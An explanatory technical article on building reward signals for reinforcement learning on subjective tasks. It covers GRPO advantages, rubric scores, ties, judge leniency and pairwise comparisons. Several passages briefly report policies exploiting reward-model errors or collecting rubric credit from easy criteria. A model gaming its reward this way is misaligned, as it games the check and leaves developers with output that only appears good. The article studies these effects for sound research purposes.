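# Reward signals for reinforcement learning on subjective tasks: rubric scores, single comparisons and win rates against fixed reference responses

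## How does a model learn from reward when no answer can be checked?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A procedure assigns each response a numerical reward, and an update then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. For arithmetic or code, the reward can come from checking the response against a known answer or running a set of tests. A short story, a piece of advice or a long research report can't be checked this way, so developers base the reward on a judgment, usually made by a second language model called the judge. The judge can score each response against a list of criteria, compare it with one other response, or compare it with a fixed set of responses and count the wins. The choice of method determines which differences between responses can affect the policy's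 training.

### Tasks without a right answer

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) gives the usual definition of a verifiable task, which is one where correctness can be measured against a definitive ground truth. A task is non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the checks that work on verifiable tasks, each of which returns 1 or 0. A program can match the final answer against a stored one, run code against unit tests, or test a formal constraint such as the output format.

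Suppose the prompt asks for a eulogy. Exact matching gives 0 to every eulogy except the stored one, even those that are better. A unit test can check that the text has 300 words and mentions the right name, but it gives 1 to a moving eulogy and a dull one alike if both meet those conditions. With either method, nearly everything the policy writes earns the same reward. Eulogies are hard to check partly because people disagree about them, but even one reader with settled tastes would accept many different texts and like some more than others, on several dimensions at once. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) names factuality, relevance, completeness, organisation and style.

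The boundary between checkable and subjective tasks is less clear than the definition suggests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that unit tests are always incomplete and that answer checkers in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues collected 168 cases in which a rule-based mathematics checker and a language model disagreed about whether two expressions were equivalent, and the language model was right in 94% of them. Language-model judges are therefore useful on checkable tasks too. On subjective tasks, the only alternative is to ask people, and a poor substitute for a verifier does damage. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models optimised on open-ended writing without a verifier tend towards fluent but low-quality text.

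### From human preferences to model judges

The earliest approach was to learn the reward from human judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces this idea to TAMER, in which people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people choose between clips of Atari play and trained a reward predictor on the choices. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, first for narrow tasks such as summarisation and then for general instructions with InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

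Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. The reward model then scores responses in place of people while the policy trains. This classic reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, without writing out any reasoning first. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that this makes it easy to exploit and weak on complex tasks. They instead use a language model that reasons in text and then compares several responses. In their experiments, it beat both classic reward models and rule-based checkers on mathematics and physics, as well as on instruction-following tasks with no checkable answer.

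The replacement is partial. Developers still use classic reward models, and many model judges learned their preferences from human labels in the first place.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO, an older, related algorithm, trains an extra network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Mroueh explains that GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward of a few sampled responses.

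1. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt. Each response is a rollout; *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), for instance, uses groups of eight.
2. A judge or a checker gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes the group's mean reward m and standard deviation s, and from them the advantage of each rollout:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

4. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, more strongly the larger the advantage. Every token of a rollout shares the same advantage. Clipping limits how much the update can gain by moving the probabilities in one step, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

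Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. *OR Else* (2026) notes that they differ in how they compute s. The figures below use the version in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size.

Under this formula, the advantages depend only on the relative differences among rewards for rollouts of the same prompt, which matters more for subjective tasks than for mathematics. Adding 0.3 to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, because the mean also rises by 0.3. A judge that scores every rollout in the group too low by the same amount therefore does no harm. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the formula.

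When every rollout in a group has the same reward, the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero, and standard implementations set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes. The group then yields no reward-driven update, however good its rollouts are. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that the same happens with rubrics, so the policy learns nothing from the reward when eight rollouts all score full marks, just as when all eight score zero.

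Subjective rewards often reduce to pass or fail. Mroueh shows that if a share p of the group passes, each pass has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)), so the rarer outcome has the larger advantage in absolute value. With one pass in four rollouts, the pass gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With three passes in four, each pass gets +0.58 and the single failure gets −1.73.

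### Latent quality

To ask whether a reward is any good, one needs something to compare it with. The usual device is latent quality, an unobserved number q for each response that stands for its merit and that the judge's verdicts reflect imperfectly. The Bradley–Terry model links the two. It sets the chance that response i beats response j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qᵢ − qⱼ)))

The probability that one response beats another is the logistic function of the difference in their quality. Two equally good responses each win half the time. A response that leads by 0.1 wins 52% of comparisons, one that leads by 1.1 wins 75%, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%.

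Researchers have used the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models since the early work on human preferences. Training adjusts the reward model to score the response people preferred above the one they rejected, and the logistic function turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that this objective constrains only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level. A score of −0.2 therefore means that a response is 0.6 worse than one scored 0.4, but not that it is bad in absolute terms.

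Latent quality is a strong assumption. It places all responses on a single scale, but real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) includes a repair step for such cycles. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a cycle by chance, but it can't represent one as a stable preference. Its basic form also doesn't allow ties. It remains useful because it predicts how often an honest but noisy judge will get a comparison wrong.

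### Three ways to build the number

A rubric score rates each response on its own, so in principle the same text gets the same score regardless of the policy's other responses. The judge reads the response with a list of criteria or one overall scale, and a formula turns the verdicts into a number. With five yes/no items of equal weight, the reward can take six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

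In a pairwise comparison, a judge decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. To turn this into a reward, developers pick a reference response for each prompt and have the judge compare every rollout with it. A win gives 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Some systems instead use the probability the judge assigns to the rollout being better. In the baseline used by Wang and colleagues, the reference is the response the current policy produces when it always picks the most likely next token, so the reference changes as the policy does. Other developers take the reference from a stronger model and keep it fixed.

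To compute a win rate, a judge compares the response with several references and takes the share of wins, counting a tie as half a win. The references are called anchors if they stay fixed during training and all rollouts for a prompt are compared with the same ones. With four anchors, the reward can take nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, while a single comparison allows three. A group of eight rollouts then needs 32 judge calls instead of eight, not counting any repeats to make the verdicts more consistent.

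### What a good reward has to do

Writers on the subject use "variance" for both useful spread, which is the difference in reward between good and poor rollouts, and judge noise, which is the unwanted difference in reward when the judge reads the same rollout twice. The variance of the rewards in a group includes both, and GRPO does not separate them. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a group whose rewards differ only by noise ends up with advantages as large as those of a group with real differences.

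*p1* (2026) shows how much this distinction can matter on a different problem, training a model to write better system prompts for tasks with checkable answers. It split the variance of the reward into a part from differences between system prompts and a part from sampling several answers under the same prompt. Across ten competition mathematics problems, training gained more where the part from differences between prompts was larger. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for creative writing, but the same split applies to any judge that can score a response more than once. However, a judge that always favours longer answers does so on every reading, so its preference counts as spread rather than noise even though it isn't useful.

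Sparsity is how often the reward fails to distinguish between responses. It can be measured by the tie rate, which is the share of response pairs in a group with the same reward, and by the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. Coarse scales raise both. *IdeaReward* (2026) measured how 21 evaluators rated research ideas. Language models that could give only integer ratings often had exact-tie rates above 40 to 60%, while reward models with decimal outputs tied far less. The study did not train a policy on these scores.

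Saturation, where nearly every response gets the highest or the lowest reward, is a common cause of sparsity. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into both kinds in *QUEST* while designing a reward for long research reports. At first their judge marked each rubric criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the total scores were near 1. They then had the judge compare each report with one from a teacher model and return a win, tie or loss. Because their own model was still weaker than the teacher, it lost almost every time. They dropped both designs. The options they describe do not include a win rate against several references of different strength.

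Wang and colleagues set two requirements for a reward. It should rank responses correctly, and the gap between two rewards should be proportional to the gap in quality. Calibration is the second requirement, applied across different prompts and different points in training. A reward can rank every response correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for example by giving 1.00 to an excellent story, 0.99 to a decent one and 0 to a poor one.

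### An accurate reward can still teach slowly

Until recently, developers chose reward models mostly by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that accuracy is not enough. Reward variance, the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy is likely to give, also matters. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses, so tied pairs contribute zero. Accuracy does not measure the size of these differences.

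Their main theorem sets a minimum on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. This minimum scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. The bound follows from how language models turn scores into probabilities. When the likely responses all get nearly the same reward, the gradient that drives learning is close to zero, and so are the higher derivatives, so training cannot quickly leave the flat region. This can happen even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if it ranks the responses correctly but gives the likely ones nearly equal rewards. Because the likely responses depend on the policy, a reward model that suits one policy may train another slowly.

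Razin and colleagues used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong public reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on different data mixtures. On the policy's own responses, these models ordered 59% to 66% of pairs correctly and had reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. They made a sixth by compressing the range of the true reward without changing its order, which gave 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. Training on this sixth model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the five imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

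After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate but to train the policy slowly, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where the true reward under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy learned to exploit their errors.

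It is unclear how far these results carry over to rubrics, single comparisons and win rates, because the study tested only reward models that output a single continuous number. The main runs also used RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, which would restore the spread of rewards that had been squeezed together. Additional experiments on matching reward models to policies did use GRPO. Under GRPO, a small spread seems to be harmful mainly because judge noise hides small differences and a coarse scale rounds them to ties. Neither problem arises with a noiseless, continuous reward, so the theorem does not settle how serious they are.

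*MMR1* (2025) proves a related bound for a simpler algorithm, showing that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and uses this to choose training prompts. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to the rewards to raise their variance and reports faster and better training. Razin and colleagues' theorem doesn't readily explain this, because it concerns how far a reward separates different responses, and noise that averages out to zero doesn't separate them. Any benefit must have another cause, perhaps that the noise breaks up groups in which every response receives the same reward.

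Shang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Razin's, studied how reward errors affect training. They showed for a simplified class of policies that a mediocre response can delay training for an arbitrarily long time if the policy is already more likely to produce it than the best response. The mediocre response gains probability whenever it scores above average, while the best response appears too rarely to catch up. A reward that scores the mediocre response too low can therefore speed up learning. They also devised versions of accuracy that weight each ranking error by how much it harms training. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

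### Four rollouts and a five-item rubric

Suppose a policy writes four short stories for one prompt, with latent qualities 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2. A judge scores each story on a rubric with five yes/no items. The first three stories each meet four items and the last meets three, so the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. These numbers are invented but not unusual.

| Rollout | Latent quality | Rubric score | Advantage from rubric | Advantage if quality were the reward |
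|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.58 | +1.27 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.58 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| D | −0.2 | 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.52 |

The rubric puts no pair in the wrong order, but it ties three of the six pairs, all among the best stories. Story A therefore gets the same push as story C, which is average for the group and would get no push if the reward were the latent quality. The policy learns to avoid stories like D, but not what sets A apart.

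A pass-or-fail test that three of the four stories passed would also give exactly these advantages. The stories received only two of the six possible scores, and the size of the gap between those two scores doesn't affect the advantages. They would be the same if D had scored 0 instead of 0.6.

If the judge instead gives story A credit for the fifth item, the rewards become 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the advantages become +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This single yes/no verdict more than doubles the push towards A and removes the push towards B and C. That is a large improvement if the verdict was sound. But the reward would be the same if the verdict was a slip that the judge would reverse on a second reading, so the policy's update can't take the difference into account.

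## How does a rubric become a single reward number, and what does that number miss?

A rubric splits the question of how good a response is into smaller questions that a judge can answer one at a time. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark work against stated criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by level of detail. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, an analytic rubric yields a score for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric is a list of statements that are either true or false of the response. Developers who train with rubrics commonly use atomic ones and write a separate list for each prompt.

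### From criteria to a weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula. A prompt has k criteria, and criterion j has a weight wⱼ. The judge returns cⱼ = 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are applying the right formula and recommending a dose of about 150 milliequivalents. The three important ones are explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, showing the calculation, and using the patient's own values. An optional criterion rewards a remark on how severe the deficit is, and a "pitfall" criterion covers the risk of overcorrection. In training, essential, important,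 optional and pitfall criteria had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the weights here add up to 5.3.

A response that meets every criterion except the one for the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A response that recommends the right dose but leaves out the patient's values and the optional remark also scores 0.81, because the weights of those two criteria (0.7 and 0.3) add up to the dose criterion's 1.0. GRPO treats the two responses as equally good, but few doctors would. The seven verdicts can combine in 128 ways, but these weights produce only 34 different rewards, and equal weights would produce eight.

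Gunjal and colleagues word pitfalls positively, so a response earns credit for avoiding them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead allows negative weights for undesirable behaviour and divides by the sum of the positive weights only, so the reward can fall below zero. The two conventions are equivalent under GRPO if the verdicts and weight sizes match, because the rewards then differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which cancel out. For the same reason, dividing by the total weight hardly affects the advantages under GRPO, but it matters for algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation and when developers add the rubric score to another reward.

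### One overall score from the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the response and the entire rubric, including each criterion's importance, and returns one rating from 1 to 10, which is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Developers no longer have to choose numerical weights, and the judge can consider how criteria interact, but developers can't trace a low score to a particular criterion, and the reward has only ten levels. Implicit aggregation also needs fewer judge calls. Their rubrics average 7.5 criteria and they use 16 rollouts per prompt, so judging every criterion separately takes about 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for overall ratings.

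*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a statistical argument for judging each criterion separately. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, with mean zero and variance τ², the mean of M equally weighted criteria has an error variance of τ²/M. Independence is doubtful, since a lenient judge errs in the same direction on many criteria. Averaging also shrinks some differences that the reward should capture. When two responses differ on a single criterion, the gap between their rewards is 1/M, while the typical error falls only to τ/√M. A long rubric can therefore detect broad differences in quality well but narrow ones poorly.

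### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

Gunjal and colleagues tested both forms of aggregation by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. They used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In two baselines, the judge gave a 1–10 rating without a rubric, and in one of them it also saw a reference answer. A further variant applied four generic criteria, such as conciseness, to every prompt.

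The overall rating with a prompt-specific rubric did best. It improved on the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its advantage over ratings with a reference answer was small. The weighted sum did somewhat worse than the overall rating, and generic criteria did worse than prompt-specific ones.

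A further experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All its rubric rewards were overall ratings.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| 1–10 rating with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

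Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. The rubric's advantage over the plain rating was 8.1 points when neither method had a reference answer and 4.2 points when both did. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric significantly surpassed the rating with a reference, but their table shows a difference of 0.3 points.

The weights seem to have mattered less than the range of criteria. Training on essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%.

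HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged responses in both training and the main evaluation, so the results may favour policies that suit that judge. The GPQA gain avoids this problem but is weak evidence about subjective writing. The experiment also didn't test pairwise comparisons or win rates. In the closest method it tested, the judge saw a reference answer but still gave each response a score from 1 to 10.

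Rubicon, another system from 2025, by Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, uses the term "rubric anchors". Zhang and colleagues list it among methods in which a judge checks responses against predefined criteria, so these anchors are criteria, not fixed reference responses.

### Why scores tie and saturate

A yes/no criterion separates rollouts only if some meet it and others don't. If each rollout passes with probability p, all G rollouts in a group get the same verdict with probability

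pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why pass/fail rewards stall. At a pass rate of 10%, all eight rollouts get the same reward in 43% of groups, and at 95% they do in 66%. Using several criteria helps because rollouts that tie on one can differ on another, but it helps less as the policy improves. If a policy independently meets each of seven criteria 99% of the time, all eight rollouts get full marks in 57% of groups.

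Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries. When the reward combined graded rubric scores with measures of retrieval quality, it varied within 44% of groups, compared with only 6.5% under a pass/fail reward. Since retrieval quality was also part of the reward, we can't attribute the whole difference to the rubric.

In the training runs of *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, when all responses in a group received the same score, it was almost always because every response met every criterion. A fixed rubric can therefore stop providing a training signal while the policy's responses still differ in ways that readers would notice.

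This point comes sooner when the judge is lenient. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases in which a judge accepts a generic statement in place of the specific information a criterion requires. A response that omits the information then ties with or beats one that includes it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this leniency in a judge with 1.7 billion parameters. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, the judge wrongly accepted criteria in 33.7% of its decisions and wrongly rejected them in 4.2%. In one case, it credited a response with explaining that fusion converts mass into energy, though the response stated only that stars fuse hydrogen into helium. Partial credit doesn't necessarily prevent such inflation, since QUEST's scores were bunched together even on a three-step scale.

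Rewards can also saturate without exact ties. Xie, Zhao and colleagues trained policies with judges that wrote yes/no verdicts and with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and output the probability that a response meets a criterion. The table compares three of these judges. The agreement column uses macro-F1, which averages performance on met and unmet criteria and equals 1 when a judge matches GPT-4o perfectly. The untrained policy scored 0.232.

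| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses | Standard deviation of rewards within a group | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.835 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Probe on an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter model | 0.609 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The larger probe agreed best with GPT-4o but trained the weakest policy. It gave nearly every rollout a reward close to 1, and GRPO would have turned the tiny differences between them into full-sized advantages. Reward spread alone doesn't explain the results either, since the judge with the widest spread came second. The spreads were measured on only eight groups of four rollouts, and the probes used for training had less training data than those in the agreement test.

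Graded scores can bunch together too. When training on tasks with images, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a text-similarity score could exceed 0.9 both for a response with one mistake and for one with ten. They stretch the scores on each criterion within a group before adding them up. If the scores fall on both sides of a pass threshold, they spread them over the range from 0 to 1. If all the scores are below the threshold, they cap them at 0.5 so that a group of failures can't produce a top mark. Stretching enlarges judge noise along with real differences, but it also addresses a problem that *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies. A judge may separate good responses from bad ones by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another, so equal weights have unequal effects.

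### How the form of the verdict affects training

Zhang and colleagues kept the rubrics and the training algorithm fixed and changed how the judge gave its verdicts. They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science prompts, using groups of eight. The judge was either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A larger model then graded the policies from all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject on two test sets, giving 16 matched comparisons between protocols. In the standard protocol, the judge considered one criterion per call, wrote a critique and then answered true or false.

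Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true/false produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as judge, but in only three of eight with the smaller judge. Many of the differences were small. With GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 0.164 on HealthBench after training on ratings and 0.158 after training on true/false verdicts, and the true/false score had a standard deviation of 0.014 across runs. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four tests.

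Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tie rate with a group of eight responses, six with a reward of 0.8, one with 0.6 and one with 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%. Because the group is not uniform, its advantages are not all zero. They are +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last, so the update mainly discourages the worst response and treats the six best alike.

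The finer scale didn't make judgments consistently more accurate. Judged against the combined labels of three stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings than with true/false verdicts in all four of its settings, while the smaller judge was more accurate with ratings in three. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings, but the measure of repeatability favours them because a rating that moves from 7 to 6 still counts as 90% agreement, while a reversed true/false verdict counts as none.

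Having the judge give its verdict before its critique produced the highest mean, sometimes jointly, in 12 of 16 cases, with the clearest benefit for the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Judging all criteria in one call saved computation but gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the list. For the 1.7-billion-parameter policy on science prompts, this raised the tie rate from 26.3% to 63.6%.

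But fewer ties did not always mean a better policy. When the 1.5-billion-parameter policy was trained on medicine with the smaller judge, giving the verdict first raised the tie rate from 36.3% to 43.7%, yet the policy improved on both medical tests. In one GPT-OSS-20B setting, leaving out the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the policy performed about as well as before. These tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run per setting, so they may not describe later training.

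None of these protocols used one overall rating to train a policy, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues did use overall scores from 0 to 100, but only to choose among finished responses. Choosing the best of four raised the average result by 7.8 points over a single response, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2. They did not test pairwise comparisons or win rates as rewards.

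### Using the judge's confidence to break ties

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Arrow*, keep the true/false question but use the judge's confidence in place of its verdict. Before a language model writes "true" or "false", it assigns a probability to each word. The score for criterion k is the difference:

dₖ = p(true) − p(false)

This number runs from −1 to 1 and replaces the 0 or 1 in the weighted sum. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.90, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.10. An ordinary verdict would count both as a full pass.

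Jiang and colleagues tested the method on pairs of responses where the better one was known. On 488 pairs from the InfoBench benchmark, true/false scores ordered 312 correctly, ordered 36 wrongly and tied 140. Confidence scores preserved 305 of the correct orderings, resolved 98 of the ties correctly and corrected 5 of the errors, for a total of 408 correct pairs. Using the true/false scores and breaking ties by coin toss would get 382 right on average.

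Confidence scores ordered 315 of 444 IFBench pairs correctly, while tossing a coin for the ties would be expected to get 312 or 313 right. The study's control, which used random probabilities for every verdict, resolved 67 IFBench ties, compared with 68 for the confidence scores, but spoiled nearly half of the orderings that had been correct. The judge's confidence therefore helped separate tied responses on the other benchmark, but helped very little on IFBench.

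The usefulness of confidence scores also depends on the quality of the judge. Xie, Zhao and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model and got an agreement score of 0.449, barely higher than the 0.443 for the model's written verdicts. Jiang and colleagues train their judge, together with a model that writes the rubrics, on human preferences. With GRPO, the complete system raised a policy's average on instruction-following and chat tests from 56.1 to 65.4, compared with 63.0 for Skywork, a classic reward model. This result doesn't isolate the contribution of the confidence scores.

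### What disappears in the sum

Xie, Zhao and colleagues argue that criterion-level labels hold more information than a preference. You can use the labels of two responses to compute their totals and find the winner, but you can't tell from the winner alone which criteria either response met. With six yes/no criteria, each response has one of 64 possible patterns, while a preference has three possible outcomes, including a tie. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) estimates that when a judge compares two responses on K equally weighted criteria at once, the verdict carries on the order of 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone.

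The argument applies to preferences that follow from the rubric. A judge comparing two complete stories might prefer one for a quality that no criterion mentions, and the labels would not show what that quality was.

GRPO receives only the total, so a difference between two patterns of verdicts affects training only if it changes that total, and it helps only if the weights reflect what matters. When both conditions hold, the total holds more information than a preference, because it shows how far apart the responses are as well as which is better. The total can also be more reliable than the separate verdicts. In Xie, Zhao and colleagues' audit, a human annotator agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criterion verdicts, weighted by importance, and on 96% of the preferences computed from them. The audit covered 50 pairs and excluded any that GPT-4o had scored equally.

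In every case, the reward omits which criteria a response met, and this can make the policy worse at something it has just learned. In the earlier example of four stories, three met four rubric items and story D met three. Suppose only D met the item on a satisfying ending. Its advantage is still −1.73, so the update discourages the only story with a good ending. *CriPO* (2026) calls such criteria "suppressed". It calls a criterion that no rollout meets "unexplored", because the reward then gives the policy no information about how to meet it.

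A plain sum also lets minor strengths make up for a serious failure, as in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that each criterion earns a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a policy can collect reward by meeting the easy ones. It proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a response meets every criterion in a group. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead adjusts each criterion's score for its dependence on others. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more.

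Such rules use the individual labels before summing discards them. Yu and colleagues' rule would give the response without the recommended dose a score of 0 instead of 0.81. It would also give 0 to every other response that failed an essential criterion, whether that response was otherwise excellent or got nothing right. Early in training, when most rollouts fail something essential, the rule can't rank these failures against each other, but the plain sum still can.

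## Do judges tell responses apart better by comparing them than by scoring them?

A judge that gives three stories the same score may still prefer one when it reads them side by side. If so, some ties occur because the judge was asked for scores, and comparisons could reveal differences that the scores don't show. Researchers have tested this first on people and then on language models, mostly using existing responses without training a policy.

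### When a comparison is worth more than a score

Scores seem to hold more information than a comparison, since two responses' scores also show which is better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) point out in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that this argument assumes people compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, a comparison would contain the errors of both scores. If those errors were independent, each with standard deviation σ, the error in the difference would have standard deviation √2 × σ, and the verdict would also discard the size of the difference.

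Researchers gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some workers gave a number for each item, while others picked the larger of two. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors on all seven tasks, and the median worker finished 27% to 73% sooner. The gap in errors was widest for distances between cities, where the error rate was 17% for direct comparison and 46% for scoring. It was narrowest for rating product taglines, the task closest to creative writing, where the rates were 29% and 31%. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.

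Lower noise has to make up for the lost detail. To find out when it does, Shah and colleagues modelled a score as an item's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison returns only the sign of the quality difference plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o. With n judgments spread evenly over d items, the best estimate from scores has an average squared error of

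d × σ_c² / n

With d items, n judgments and noise σ_o in each comparison, the error from comparing is d × σ_o² / n times a factor that depends on how far apart the items are relative to σ_o. The error from scoring shrinks at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so the number of judgments or items doesn't affect which method is better. Comparing is better when the noise in a single comparison is low enough relative to the noise in a single score.

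The theorem doesn't determine exactly how low that is. Even in the most favourable case, its bounds guarantee an advantage for comparison only when σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and they leave a wide range undecided. Shah and colleagues therefore advise measuring both kinds of noise on a few items with known answers. Very clear verdicts also have a drawback, because if one item beats another every time, the results give their order but little information about the distance between them.

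When the researchers combined the answers of five workers, comparisons gave roughly half the squared error of scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). Scores had a very slightly lower error for counting spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but this difference was far smaller than the variation between repeated draws of workers. Comparisons ranked the items better on all three tasks analysed this way.

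Accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that comparing every item with one central item gives an error within a constant factor of the best possible. So does splitting the items into two sets and comparing each item in one set with each item in the other. Comparing each item only with the next gives a much larger error as the number of items grows. A group of rollouts judged against one shared reference response has the first layout, and a group judged against several anchors has the second. The theory therefore gives no reason to rule out either layout, although the constant factors could matter a great deal with only eight rollouts.

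### Agreement within a prompt

Language models may not judge as people do. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a platform that ranks chatbots by human preference. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt on a scale of 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference labels, quality scores that are only a proxy for true quality.

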